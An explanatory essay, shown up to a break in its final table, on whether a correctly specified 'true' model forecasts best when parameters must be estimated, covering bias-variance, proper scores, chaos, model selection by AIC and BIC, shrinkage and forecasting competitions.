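# Is the true model the best basis for forecasting when every working model is approximate?

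## What a true model is and how forecasts are judged

A forecasting model uses past observations to predict later ones. Statisticians call a model true when it has the same structure as the process that produces the observations. Statisticians and philosophers of science have long asked whether such a model also forecasts best. On average, no model forecasts better than a true model whose parameters are exactly right. But forecasters have to estimate the parameters from limited data, and nobody knows the true structure of complicated systems such as economies or ecosystems.

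Suppose an ecologist has fifty yearly counts of an insect population and wants to predict the next few. The ecologist also has the right equation for how each generation's numbers depend on the last generation's, but the counts are the only evidence about the growth rate in that equation. The ecologist could estimate the growth rate and run the equation forward, or use a cruder rule, such as always predicting the average of the fifty counts.

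In *Does “model-free” forecasting really outperform the “true” model?*, Hartig and Dormann (2013) simulated fifty populations from a known equation, each for 100 steps, and added errors of roughly 20% to the counts. They fitted the equation to the first half of each series and tested its forecasts on the second half. Because they had chosen the growth rate, they could also test forecasts that used its true value, which no field ecologist can do. Crude rules can also compete with models in the field. According to *The ecological forecast horizon, and examples of its uses and determinants*, the most accurate forecast for some wild animal populations was simply the latest observation.

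### Models, parameters and misspecification

In theoretical statistics, a model is a family of probability distributions, one for each value of its parameters. *The algebra and machine representation of statistical models* (2020) gives the formal definition. The ecologist's equation with the growth rate unspecified, combined with an assumption about the noise, is such a family. The growth rate is a parameter, and choosing its value gives one distribution in the family.

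The data-generating process is whatever produces the observations, in the world or in a simulation. (In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), the statistician Philip Dawid denies that there is one.) A model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters matches the data-generating process, which is essentially the definition in *On the role of parametrization in models with a misspecified nuisance component* (2024). A straight line is misspecified for a curved relationship, because no choice of slope and intercept makes a line curve. Unnecessary terms do not make a model misspecified in this sense. If the relationship is a straight line, a quadratic matches it when the coefficient on the squared term is zero.

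"The true model" can mean two things, and much of the dispute comes from confusing them. Both have the right structure, but the known true model also has the correct parameter values, while the fitted true model has values estimated from limited data. Hartig and Dormann could test both. An ecologist with fifty counts has only the fitted true model, and a proof that the known true model is unbeatable does not apply to it.

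### Where squared error comes from

A forecaster needs a measure of error to see how much estimation worsens a forecast. The most common is squared error, the square of the gap between prediction and outcome, so missing by 4 counts sixteen times as much as missing by 1. The forecast that minimises average squared error is the mean of the possible outcomes, given what the forecaster knows.

Suppose the forecaster predicts a quantity Y from information x. Write f(x) for the true mean of Y given x, and f̂(x) for the prediction, which depends on the sample the forecaster happened to collect. Now average the squared error over new outcomes and over all the samples the forecaster might have drawn. The result splits into three parts, in a formula that Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, takes from a standard textbook:

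E[(Y − f̂(x))²] = Var(Y) + (E[f̂(x)] − f(x))² + Var(f̂(x))

The first term is irreducible noise, the scatter of outcomes around their true mean, which remains even when forecasting with the known true model. The second is squared bias, the square of the distance between the true mean and the average prediction over all possible samples. The last is estimation variance, which measures how much the prediction varies from one sample to another.

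For example, suppose a quantity varies around a true mean of 1 with a noise variance of 9. The known true model always predicts 1, and its expected squared error is 9. The fitted true model has the right structure (a constant plus noise) but estimates the constant by averaging n observations, which adds a variance of 9/n. A crude rule that always predicts 0 has no estimation variance but a squared bias of 1, so its expected squared error is 10. With five observations, the fitted true model's expected squared error is 10.8, which is worse than the crude rule's. With nine observations, the two are equal. With a hundred, the fitted true model's error falls to 9.09, while the crude rule's remains 10.

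The crude rule's extra 1 is structural error, which comes from the model's wrong form and does not shrink with more data. The fitted true model's extra 9/n is estimation error, which normally shrinks as data accumulate. Shmueli shows that a correctly specified ordinary linear regression has zero bias, so all of its extra error is variance. With two coefficients and twenty observations, that extra error averages a tenth of the noise variance across the sample points.

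Shmueli attributes bias to misspecification, but a nonlinear model with the right structure can also give biased predictions if the fitting method biases its parameter estimates. Hartig and Dormann found this when they fitted their population equation with one common method. Bias in a forecast therefore does not by itself prove that the model's structure is wrong.

Not every measure of error splits up like this. Heskes (2025), in *Bias-variance decompositions*, proves that only one mathematical class of measures has a clean decomposition. The class includes the logarithmic loss for probability forecasts, but not absolute error or a simple count of right and wrong answers. Pfau (2025), in *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences*, derives a version of the decomposition that covers many common models fitted by maximum likelihood.

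### Scoring probabilities

Many forecasts are probabilities rather than single numbers, and judging them takes a different kind of score. A forecaster may give a 70% chance of rain, but then it either rains or it doesn't. A score is proper if someone who believes the chance is 70% can do no better, on average, than to report 70%. It is strictly proper if every other report does worse. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reviews the theory, including two widely used strictly proper scores. Lower is better in both.

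One is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with rain counted as 1 and no rain as 0. The other is the log score, minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who gave rain a probability of 0.7 gets a log score of 0.357 if it rains and 1.204 if it stays dry. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) points out that this score heavily penalises low probabilities on events that happen. If it rains, the penalty is 4.6 for someone who gave rain a 1% chance and infinite for someone who called it impossible, whereas the Brier score never exceeds 1.

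Suppose the true probability of rain is 0.7. A forecast of 0.7 has an average log loss of 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.3 × 1.204 = 0.611. A forecast of 0.5 has a log loss of 0.693 whether it rains or not. The difference, 0.082, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the forecast, which is the extra average log loss from using the wrong probabilities. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) introduces the divergence in the same way. If q is the true probability of each outcome and p is the forecast probability, the divergence is the sum of q × log(q/p) over the outcomes. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and positive otherwise. Even a perfect forecast has an average log loss of 0.611, which is the entropy of the rain and corresponds to irreducible noise in squared error.

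Here are average costs for four forecasters who issue the same probability every day, when the truth is 0.7.

| Forecast probability of rain | Average Brier score | Average log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.210 | 0.611 |
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.693 |
| 0.45 | 0.273 | 0.738 |
| 0.90 | 0.250 | 0.765 |

The true probability scores best in both columns. The Brier score ranks 0.90 ahead of 0.45, while the log score, which penalizes overconfidence more heavily, ranks 0.45 ahead. More data will not change these rankings, because the scores are already long-run averages. Waghmare and Ziegel point out more generally that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so the choice of score has to suit the purpose. When every available model is wrong, we can call one the best only after deciding which errors matter.

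Maximum likelihood, the most popular fitting method, chooses the parameter values with the lowest average log score on the sample. If the model contains the truth, those values normally approach the correct ones as data accumulate. If the model is misspecified, they approach the pseudo-true parameter, the value at which the model is closest to the data-generating process as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes this value as the actual target of the fitting procedure and warns of the danger if the scientist wanted some other quantity.

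Fitting a straight line to a curve shows the danger. Suppose y equals x² plus a little noise, and the data are spread evenly between x = 0 and x = 1. With unlimited data, least squares (which is maximum likelihood under normally distributed noise) gives a line with slope 1 and intercept −1/6. The line typically misses the curve by about 0.07, which may be good enough. At x = 2, however, it predicts 1.83, while the curve is at 4. If the data had been spread evenly between 1 and 2 instead, the slope would have been 3. The pseudo-true slope therefore depends on where the data lie as well as on the curve.

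In *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026) ask when a decision-maker should treat a pseudo-true value as if it were the true one. In the class of prior beliefs they study, this makes sense only for someone who assumed from the start that the misspecification was negligible, and small changes to those beliefs undo the result. This warning applies mostly to people who want to know the parameter itself. A forecaster who will face the same conditions as in the past can often use a pseudo-true value, because it makes the model perform as well as it can under those conditions, by the chosen measure.

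### Chaos and the logistic map

Even when the true model is known, forecasting with it also requires the present state of the system. A rough measurement of that state is enough for many systems, but for chaotic ones it is enough only for short-range forecasts.

The standard illustration is the logistic map, which is also the equation that Hartig and Dormann used for their populations, with some random noise added:

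x(next) = r x (1 − x)

Here x is the population in one generation, on a scale from 0 to 1, and r is the growth rate. May (1976), in *Simple mathematical models with very complicated dynamics*, presented equations of this type as models for species whose generations do not overlap, such as temperate-zone insects. A small population grows, and a large one shrinks because of crowding. When r is between 1 and 3, the population settles at a steady level of 1 − 1/r. As r rises above 3, the population alternates between two levels, then cycles through four, then eight, and so on. Chaos begins at about r = 3.57, and for most values above that the series looks random even though the equation contains no randomness.

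Chaos has no agreed definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) explains. For forecasting, the important feature is that chaotic behaviour is deterministic, yet tiny differences in the starting state grow until forecasts fail. The table below shows two populations with r = 3.7, one starting at 0.400 and the other at 0.401.

| Step | First population | Second population |
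|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.401 |
| 4 | 0.444 | 0.450 |
| 8 | 0.664 | 0.684 |
| 12 | 0.269 | 0.351 |
| 16 | 0.744 | 0.258 |

By step 16 one population is large and the other small. The gap does not widen at every step. A single step multiplies a small gap by roughly the size of r(1 − 2x), which is below 1 when x is near 0.5 and approaches 3.7 when x is near 0 or 1. The first step here narrows the gap from 0.0010 to 0.0007, but over the sixteen steps it grows by an average of about 47% a step. At that rate, measuring the starting population a thousand times more precisely would add only about eighteen steps of useful forecasting. Short-range forecasts can still be good, but May concluded that long-term prediction is impossible in the chaotic region even when the forecaster has every parameter exactly right.

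Du and Smith (2014), in *Rising Above Chaotic Likelihoods*, studied how hard it is to find the starting state in what they call the perfect model scenario, where the forecaster knows the exact equation and the exact value of r (they used 4) but not the starting value. They tested 1,024 candidate values, scattered evenly between 0 and 1, against 32 noisy observations, and none came close to a plausible fit. A better search, which used the equation to link the observations, recovered the starting value very precisely. But the same observations gave a much less precise estimate of the population at the end of the series, which is where a forecast has to start.

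Hartig and Dormann show that, under chaos, a single long-range run of the known true model has a larger squared error than a forecast that always predicts the plain average. Far enough ahead, the simulated population has the same mean and spread as the real one but no longer any relation to it. If that spread is σ, the difference between the two series has a spread of √2 σ, or about 1.41σ, while the plain average misses by only σ. This happens because squared error favours the mean of the possible outcomes, and a single run is just one of those outcomes. Averaging many runs of the same equation from different plausible starting values does as well as the plain average at long range. The collection of runs also gives a probability for each population size, which the average alone does not.

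## The case for forecasting from the true structure

If a forecaster's probabilities are correct, no other forecast made from the same information has a better average score under any proper scoring rule. This theorem is the main argument for seeking the true structure. It helps forecasters who have to estimate their parameters only if estimation error fades as data accumulate and a correct mechanism keeps working in conditions nobody has yet observed.

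### Why no forecast beats the true probabilities

For single-number forecasts the proof is one line. Given what a forecaster knows about an uncertain quantity Y, the expected squared error of predicting the number a is

E[(Y − a)²] = Var(Y) + (E[Y] − a)²

The forecaster has no influence on the first term. The second is zero when a is the mean of Y and positive otherwise.

For probability forecasts, proper scores favour the true probabilities by definition, so what needs proof is that a particular score is proper. For the log score, a rival forecaster's extra average loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, as Gneiting and Raftery note in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005). With q for the true probabilities and p for the rival's, it is

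Σ q log(q/p) = −Σ q log(p/q)

The logarithm of a positive number t is at most t − 1, and equals it only when t = 1. Putting p/q in place of t gives

−Σ q log(p/q) ≥ −Σ q (p/q − 1) = Σ q − Σ p = 0

because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. (If the rival also gives some probability to impossible outcomes, the gap only widens.) So the rival's average loss is never lower, and it is equal only if p matches q for every outcome.

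The proof holds however the rival arrived at p, whether by a neural network, a table of averages or a guess. But the result holds only on average. When the true chance of rain is 0.7, someone who always forecasts 0.5 gets the better log score on the 30% of days that are dry, but still does worse in the long run.

The rival must also have no better information. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) illustrates this with simulated forecasters who predict the sum of three random parts. They all know the right distributions but have seen different numbers of the parts. If each predicts the mean given what they have seen, the expected squared error is 6 for a forecaster who has seen none, 3 for one who has seen the first, and 1 for one who has seen the first two. An ecologist with a perfect equation and last year's insect count can therefore forecast less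 accurately than a neighbour who has no equation but counted the insects this morning.

### Estimation error fades, structural error stays

The theorem does not directly cover the true model when its parameters are estimated, but Gneiting and Raftery note that the estimates approach the correct values when the model is fitted with any strictly proper score, not just by maximum likelihood. With enough data, the fitted true model therefore forecasts better than any misspecified rival.

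With enough data, the true model predicts better than a simpler, wrong one. How much data it needs depends on the noise and on how wrong the simpler model is. In linear regression, each extra coefficient adds about σ²/n to the average squared error, where σ² is the noise variance and n the number of observations. If the true model has m more coefficients than a simpler model with structural error b², it predicts better once n exceeds roughly mσ²/b². With three extra coefficients and a noise variance of 9, that threshold is 27 observations if the structural error is 1, and 270 if it is 0.1. Below the threshold, the regression that leaves out real but weak influences predicts better. A defender of the true structure can reply that forecasters know roughly how much error estimation will add, and that this error falls every year as data accumulate, whereas they usually don't know the structural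 error, which never falls.

When a model's structure is right and data are plentiful, it also hardly matters which strictly proper score the forecaster uses for fitting, because they all lead to the same parameter values, as *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) points out. With a misspecified model, different scores can lead to different values, and a fit that suits a farmer who cares about average rainfall may be poor for an engineer worried about floods. The paper adds that forecasting models are generally misspecified, for instance because the modeller has assumed a particular distribution for the outcome.

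### Forecasting outside the data

The advantage of the right structure can be largest where there are no data. Take again the curve y = x², observed only between 0 and 1. The fitted straight line misses the curve by 2.17 at x = 2, however many observations are used to fit it. If a forecaster knows that the relationship is quadratic and estimates all three coefficients from fifty observations with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the typical error in the predicted mean at x = 2 is about 0.42. If the forecaster also knows that y is proportional to x², there is only one coefficient to estimate, and the typical error falls to about 0.13.

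Ecologists face this problem when they transfer a model to a place or period other than the one they built it for. In *Better Model Transfers Require Knowledge of Mechanisms*, Bouchet, Peterson and colleagues (2019) strongly agree that better prediction under new conditions requires understanding mechanisms. A correlation between a species and temperature may hold only while the species' competitors and food supply stay the same. A model of how the animal gains and uses energy is more likely to hold when they change.

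The evidence for this argument is thin. Bouchet and colleagues write that mechanistic models have rarely been tested rigorously in truly new conditions. Such models need detailed measurements, so ecologists have built them successfully only for well-studied, popular or commercially valuable species. Small changes in their parameters or starting values can also produce large biases, and they can be misspecified like any other model. As a compromise, Bouchet and colleagues recommend that ecologists keep using correlative models but ground them in well-established mechanisms.

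### Where a nearly true model exists

Eclipse forecasts come close to the ideal. The Earth and Moon move under well-understood laws, and little else disturbs them enough to matter over a few centuries. The models are still approximate, but astronomers know where most of the remaining errors come from. EclipseWise's *Solar Eclipse Predictions and the Mean Lunar Radius* lists four calculations of how long the 2017 total eclipse would last near its longest point. They range from 2 minutes 40.3 seconds to 2 minutes 44.3 seconds, depending on the assumed size of the Moon. The two that used the real, mountainous profile of the Moon's edge differ by a tenth of a second. The standard figure for the Sun's size dates from 1891 and appears to be slightly too small, which shifts the edge of the path of totality by up to 600 metres, according to *Most solar eclipse maps have a major flaw*.

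Over longer periods the main problem is the Earth's rotation. Astronomers can calculate from the orbits when the shadow will arrive, but where it falls depends on how far the Earth has turned by then. The day lengthens by about 2.3 milliseconds a century, according to EclipseWise's *Eclipse Predictions and Earth's Rotation*, and astronomers can allow for that trend. The rotation also changes irregularly, in ways that NASA's *Accuracy of Eclipse Predictions* describes as unpredictable with current knowledge. EclipseWise puts the resulting uncertainty at 612 seconds by the year 2500, or 2.6° of longitude, and at 12,341 seconds by the year 5000, or 51.4°, which could put a correctly predicted eclipse over the wrong continent.

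Games of chance are another case. The symmetry of two fair dice gives a double six a probability of 1/36, without any rolls. Someone who relied only on data from a hundred rolls would have a 6% chance of seeing no double six. If that person then forecast a probability of zero, the first double six would give that forecast an infinite log score. The last case is a simulation whose author wrote the equations, such as Hartig and Dormann's simulated populations.

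In all of these cases, few things affect the outcome, and the forecaster can learn the parameters without relying on the series they want to forecast. Astronomers bounce lasers off the Moon, gamblers count the faces of a die, and programmers can look up the values they typed in. By contrast, predators, parasites, competitors and weather all affect an insect population, all of them may be changing, and the ecologist may have only fifty counts. Boettiger (2022) writes in *The Forecast Trap* that the process behind a real system is always unknown and more complex than any model of it.

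### Meningococcal disease

Mechanistic models can forecast well even so. *Inference of transmission dynamics and retrospective forecast of invasive meningococcal disease* (Cascante-Vega, Galanti and colleagues, 2023) compares three of them with two autoregressive models, which predict future case numbers from past ones. Many healthy people carry meningococcal bacteria in the nose and throat, and in a few the bacteria enter the bloodstream and cause severe disease. The mechanistic models divide the US population into people without the bacteria, carriers, and people with the disease. Each person without the bacteria picks them up at a rate β(C + I)/N, where β is the contact rate, C the number of carriers, I the number of people with the disease and N the whole population. One model keeps the contact rate constant, another varies it by season, and the third varies a carrier's chance of falling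 ill by season.

The researchers tested the models retrospectively on US case counts from 2006 to 2020. For each month, they updated the mechanistic models with the counts up to that point and forecast cases one to six months ahead. They judged the forecasts by absolute error and by the weighted interval score, a proper score that penalises both needlessly wide ranges and ranges that miss the outcome. Over the whole period, all three mechanistic models had better interval scores than both autoregressive models at every horizon. The autoregressive models' ranges were too wide, and the simpler of the two also had larger absolute errors than the mechanistic models.

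None of the more accurate models was true. They treat the United States as one evenly mixed population and leave out vaccination and the effect of influenza, which makes the disease more likely. They badly underpredicted a spike in February 2008. When a booster dose for 16-year-olds arrived in 2011, the equations had no term for it, so the monthly updating had to account for the change. The best model's estimate of the share of people carrying the bacteria was 6.0% before 2011 and 1.6% afterwards.

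The equations may not be the only reason these models beat the autoregressive ones. For the two seasonal versions, the researchers took the length of the cycle from the whole record, including the months they were forecasting. But the version with a constant contact rate didn't use this information, and it also beat the autoregressive models. All three versions started from ranges that earlier studies had suggested for quantities such as recovery time. An autoregressive model can't use that kind of information, so being able to use it is arguably a real advantage of mechanistic models.

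Comparisons for COVID-19 have been less favourable to mechanistic models. *A comparison of short term probabilistic forecasts* found statistical time-series models at least as accurate, on average, as mechanistic ones in six large US states during the first year of the pandemic. *The influence of model structure and geographic specificity on predictive accuracy* analysed 181,851 European forecasts from 47 models and found little systematic difference between types of model after adjusting for how hard each forecast was. The horizon may matter, since in *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* (2025), mechanistic models improved relative to statistical ones when the horizon increased from 7 to 14 days.

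Beating an autoregressive model is also weak evidence that a mechanism is right. The blog post *Using predator-prey models on the Canadian lynx series* describes a simple predator-prey model that forecast 34 years of lynx data with a root mean squared error of 1,480. A standard autoregressive model had an error of 1,600, even though it was fitted to data that included those years. But an ecologist commented that the predator-prey model described the process very poorly because it puts no limit on the growth of the hare population. Another commenter got an error of 1,131 by copying an earlier stretch of the record, although hindsight may have helped them choose it.

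### What the theorem requires

The theorem assumes that the parameters are exactly right and that the process does not change. After a location shift, a lasting change in the average level of a series, the model that was true before is misspecified. The ecologist Franck Jabot argues that when a model with the right structure forecasts badly, the modeller can often diagnose the failure.

A forecaster also has to use the whole predictive distribution and match the forecast to the score. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) simulates 100,000 days of a volatile asset price. One forecaster knew the process and always predicted the true mean, while two others each predicted the same number every day.

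| Forecast | Squared error | Absolute error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| True mean | 5.07 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Always 5 | 22.73 | 4.35 | 0.87 |
| Always 0.05 | 7.61 | 0.96 | 19.24 |
| Best number for each measure, from the true distribution | 5.07 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

The true mean ranks second on absolute error, behind a forecast close to zero, and second on relative error (the miss divided by the forecast), behind a constant forecast of 5. The price is usually low and occasionally very high, so its mean is well above its median, and the median minimises expected absolute error. In the last row, the forecaster uses the same knowledge of the process but chooses the best number for each measure, and no other forecast does better in any column.

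With an improper score, even reporting the full true distribution can be a mistake. Gneiting and Raftery discuss the linear score, which is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If the true chance of rain is 0.7, a forecaster who reports 0.7 scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while one who always declares rain certain scores 0.70.

A proper score may not measure what the forecast's user cares about. In simulated fisheries, Boettiger found that the more accurate of two approximate models led to worse harvests. The true model would have given both the best forecasts and the best harvest policy, but real fishery managers don't have it.

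## The case for a simpler model that is known to be wrong

When there is little data, a forecaster who knows the right structure may still forecast better by leaving out a weak effect, because omitting it can reduce estimation error by more than it increases structural error.

### When to leave out a real effect

In an appendix, Shmueli compares two forecasters when the true model is Y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + ε, where ε is noise with variance σ². One fits both coefficients. The other leaves out x₂ and fits only the coefficient on x₁, and can have the lower expected squared error.

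Wu, Harris and McAuley (2007), in *The Use of Simplified or Misspecified Models*, derived a general condition for linear regression. Leaving out q predictors lowers the expected squared error, averaged over the data points in the sample, when

qσ² > β₂′X₂′(I − H₁)X₂β₂

Here β₂ contains the true coefficients on the q omitted predictors, and X₂ contains those predictors' values, with one row per observation. The matrix H₁ replaces any column with its least-squares prediction from the predictors kept in the model. I is the identity matrix, so (I − H₁)X₂ is the part of the omitted predictors that the kept ones cannot reproduce. The primes mark transposes, which turn the product into a sum of squares. The left side is the reduction in variance from estimating q fewer coefficients, and the right side is the squared structural error, both summed over the sample.

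Shmueli finds that noisy data and small samples favour the simpler model, even though it is wrong. So do omitted predictors that have small coefficients, vary little or are highly correlated with the predictors that remain.

Suppose x₁ and x₂ each have mean 0 and variance 1 in the sample, with a correlation of 0.8. The noise variance is 1 and the true value of β₂ is 0.3. Since x₁ accounts for 0.8² = 64% of the variation in x₂, only 36% is left over, and the condition becomes

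1 > 0.3² × 0.36 × n = 0.0324n

So dropping x₂ helps when n is below 1/0.0324, or about 31. Here is the expected squared error beyond the noise for a smaller and a larger sample.

| Sample size | Predictors used | Structural error | Estimation error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Both | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 20 | x₁ only | 0.032 | 0.050 | 0.082 |
| 50 | Both | 0 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 50 | x₁ only | 0.032 | 0.020 | 0.052 |

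The wrong model predicts better with 20 observations, but the fitted true model predicts better with 50. Even at n = 20, dropping x₂ lowers the squared error, including the noise, by only less than 2%, from 1.100 to 1.082.

Under this condition, it is better to leave out a single predictor if its true coefficient is smaller than the standard error of the estimate (the typical size of the estimation error). In the example, the true coefficient is 0.3, so the predictor should be left out with 20 observations, where the standard error is 0.37, and kept with 50, where it is 0.24.

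These figures apply to new outcomes at the same values of x₁ and x₂ as in the sample. If the new values are instead fresh draws from the same normal distribution, the break-even point rises slightly, to about 34 observations. The short model also relies on x₁ as a stand-in for x₂, so its structural error would rise from 0.032 to 0.148 if the two were no longer correlated.

*On Using Predictive-ability Tests in the Selection of Time-series Prediction Models* (Costantini and Kunst, 2018) found the same trade-off in simulated time series. In the true model, each value depends on the previous value and the previous random shock. The paper compared this model, with both coefficients estimated, to a shorter one that leaves out the shock. With 50 observations, the shorter model had the lower squared error over a sizeable range of coefficient values for which it was wrong. The range shrank when the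 sample doubled to 100.

Better predictions are weak evidence that a model is closer to the truth, a warning Shmueli takes from work by Hagerty and Srinivasan.

### Simplicity as an estimate of accuracy

A forecaster can't apply the condition because it depends on the true coefficients, which are unknown. The forecaster has to use the data to choose a model, and philosophers long doubted that this was possible. Many curves fit any set of points, and a complicated enough curve passes through all of them, so the choice among them seemed to rest on background theory, prior beliefs or a preference for simplicity.

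In *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories*, Forster and Sober (1994) argued that a theorem by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike explains why simpler models can predict better. Suppose a forecaster fits a model with k adjustable parameters by maximum likelihood. The log-likelihood on the sample overstates how well the model will fit new data, on average by about k, because the fitted parameters have partly adapted to the noise. Subtracting k from the log-likelihood therefore gives an estimate of how well the fitted model will predict new data from the same process.

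On this account, a forecaster can prefer a simple model without believing that the world is simple. An extra parameter is worth adding if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 1. The theorem requires a fairly large sample and a process that does not change. One philosophical objection is that science aims at more than accurate predictions. Newton's theory of gravity, for example, also gave astronomers several independent ways to measure the same quantities, and the results agreed.

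### AIC and BIC

Akaike's estimate, multiplied by −2, is the Akaike information criterion, or AIC. Its main rival is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC. The forecaster computes one of them for each candidate model and picks the lowest value. With L for the maximised likelihood,

AIC = −2 log L + 2k

BIC = −2 log L + k log n

With eight or more observations, BIC penalises each parameter more heavily than AIC does. As Costantini and Kunst summarise the theory, selection by AIC optimises prediction, whereas BIC finds the correct model, if it is among the candidates, but makes slightly larger prediction errors. Statisticians call BIC consistent because its chance of picking the true model approaches 1 as data accumulate. AIC is not consistent, because it keeps an irrelevant predictor about 16% of the time even in very large samples. This does little harm to the forecasts, since in such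 samples the predictor's estimated coefficient is close to zero.

Yang (2005), in *Can the strengths of AIC and BIC be shared?*, proved that no criterion can both find the true model and predict as well as possible, if predicting well means minimising the worst-case error. For each sample size, the worst case is the true relationship that gives a selection method its largest expected error. AIC makes this error shrink as fast as any method can as the sample grows, but no consistent criterion, meaning one that finds the true model given enough data, does so.

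To be sure of eventually rejecting an irrelevant predictor, a consistent criterion must require stronger evidence as the sample grows. With a million observations and known noise variance, BIC keeps a predictor only if its estimated coefficient is more than 3.7 standard errors from zero, while AIC's threshold is always 1.4. Suppose the true coefficient is 3 standard errors from zero. BIC drops the predictor about three-quarters of the time, and the resulting structural error is nine times the variance saved. AIC drops it about 6% of the time. More data would solve the problem for that coefficient, but a smaller one would then have the same problem.

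Yang also showed that Bayesian model averaging, which weights the candidates by their probability instead of picking one, cannot achieve the best worst-case rate either. A forecaster may still be able to tell from the data whether one of the candidates is true or the truth is too complicated for any of them. According to *Parametric or nonparametric?* (2012), a forecaster who can do this, and picks AIC or BIC accordingly, predicts efficiently in both cases when the sample is large. This is consistent with Yang's result, which concerns the worst case at each sample size.

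The number of parameters is also an imperfect measure of simplicity. *Counterexamples to Parsimony and BIC* gives pairs of regression models in which BIC almost certainly picks the one with fewer parameters in large samples, even though the other predicts better. In one pair, the model with one predictor overfits more than the model with two.

### When confidence decides

Sometimes competition between the people who use models determines which model is chosen. In *Competing Models*, Montiel Olea, Ortoleva and colleagues (2017) imagine an auction for an asset whose value depends on how accurately its owner can predict some quantity. The bidders all see the same data but disagree about which variables matter. Each bids what they think the asset is worth to them, so the bidder who expects the smallest prediction error wins.

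A bidder's expected squared error comes from the noise they believe is in the system and their uncertainty about the coefficients. With little data, bidders who use few variables have an advantage because they have fewer coefficients to estimate. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that, under the prior beliefs they assume, the winner after a single observation always uses just one variable. With a lot of data, uncertainty about the coefficients disappears. Bidders who ignore a relevant variable then have to treat its effect as noise, so they are less confident and stop winning.

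Montiel Olea and colleagues also simulated auctions with six variables, five of which mattered, and 63 bidders, one for every possible selection of variables. As the sample grew from 1 to 50 observations, the winners used more variables, and the bidder with the true model won more often. But the bidder who used all six variables also kept winning some auctions. The researchers prove that a model with irrelevant variables can keep beating the true one, however large the sample.

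These results are about confidence, and the most confident bidder may not be the most accurate. In the earlier example with 50 observations, suppose both bidders know the noise variance is 1 and start with vague beliefs about the coefficients. The bidder who uses only x₁ expects a squared error of 1.020, and the bidder who uses both predictors expects 1.040. The first bidder wins the auction but has a true expected error of 1.052. *Competing Models* therefore explains how simple models can prevail among people with little data, but it is not evidence that the people who use them forecast better.

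### Shrinking a coefficient instead of dropping it

Dropping a predictor lowers the variance by setting its coefficient to zero. Defenders of the true model can reasonably reply that shrinking the estimated coefficient part of the way towards zero also lowers the variance, while keeping the model's structure right.

One way to do this is to add a penalty to least squares that grows with the square of the coefficient. Suppose the forecaster guesses that β₂ is about g in size, without knowing its sign, and sets the penalty to suit. In the worked example, this multiplies the least-squares estimate of β₂ by

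0.36n / (0.36n + 1/g²)

and the forecaster then adjusts the coefficient on x₁ to match. If g is 0.3, the factor is 0.39 with 20 observations and 0.62 with 50. It approaches 1 as data accumulate, so the structural error that dropping x₂ would cause never sets in.

The table compares this method with the earlier ones, again by expected squared error beyond the noise. The forecaster knows the noise variance but has to choose or estimate everything else.

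| Method | n = 20 | n = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Fit both coefficients | 0.100 | 0.040 |
| Always drop x₂ | 0.082 | 0.052 |
| Let AIC decide whether to drop x₂ | 0.101 | 0.049 |
| Let BIC decide whether to drop x₂ | 0.100 | 0.054 |
| Shrink, guessing that β₂ is about 0.3 | 0.070 | 0.032 |
| Shrink, guessing 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.038 |
| Shrink, guessing 0.6 | 0.079 | 0.036 |

Shrinking beats both the full fit and the short model with 20 observations and with 50, even when the guess is half or twice the true value. Dropping x₂ helps with 20 observations but does harm with 50.

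At n = 20, choosing between the two models with AIC or BIC is not noticeably better than always fitting both coefficients. Both criteria tend to keep x₂ in the samples where noise has exaggerated its coefficient. At n = 50, BIC does worse than always dropping x₂.

So the short model's advantage at n = 20 is in estimation. It keeps an unreliable coefficient small, and a forecaster can do that without a false model by shrinking the estimate. Shrinking does need a reasonable guess, however. With a guess of 0.15, the shrunken estimate becomes slightly worse than the plain one once there are more than 61 observations. The short model also has a practical advantage that the table leaves out, because nobody has to measure x₂ or even know that it matters.

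### The Makridakis competitions

With real data nobody knows the true coefficients, so forecasters have tested simple methods in open competitions, and the results gave those methods their good reputation. Spyros Makridakis and colleagues published the first large competition in 1982, with 1,001 series from business, economics and demography. Simple methods such as exponential smoothing, which forecasts with an average that gives recent observations more weight, did about as well as much more elaborate ones. Theta, a method close to exponential smoothing with an added trend, won the third competition, M3, published in 2000.

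The later M competitions weakened the case for simpler models. The winner of M4, held in 2018 with 100,000 series, combined exponential smoothing with a neural network. The runner-up used machine learning to decide how much weight to give each of several standard methods. In M5, which used Walmart's sales, the winner averaged machine-learning models trained on many products. All three entries learned from many series together, whereas a classical method normally estimates its parameters from the single series it forecasts.

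Pretrained time-series models are large neural networks that are trained on a huge collection of series and then applied to new series without further fitting. Google's TimesFM-3, released in August 2026, has 330 million parameters and was trained on more than a trillion data points. In *Foundation or Formula?*, Ebrahim and El-Kotory (2026) compared it with other methods on 1,000 monthly series from M4, using M4's overall error score, in which a simple benchmark gets 1 and lower is better. The M4 runner-up scored 0.831, the M4 winner 0.848 and TimesFM-3 0.862. Automatic ARIMA, which predicts a series from its own past values and past errors and uses a version of AIC to set the details, scored 0.891. Theta scored 0.926.

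If large models needed more data than small ones, pretrained models would do worst on short series. Ebrahim and El-Kotory tested this by hiding all but the last 24 months of each history. The table shows mean absolute error, scaled by the typical year-to-year change in each series.

| Method | Last 24 months | Full history |
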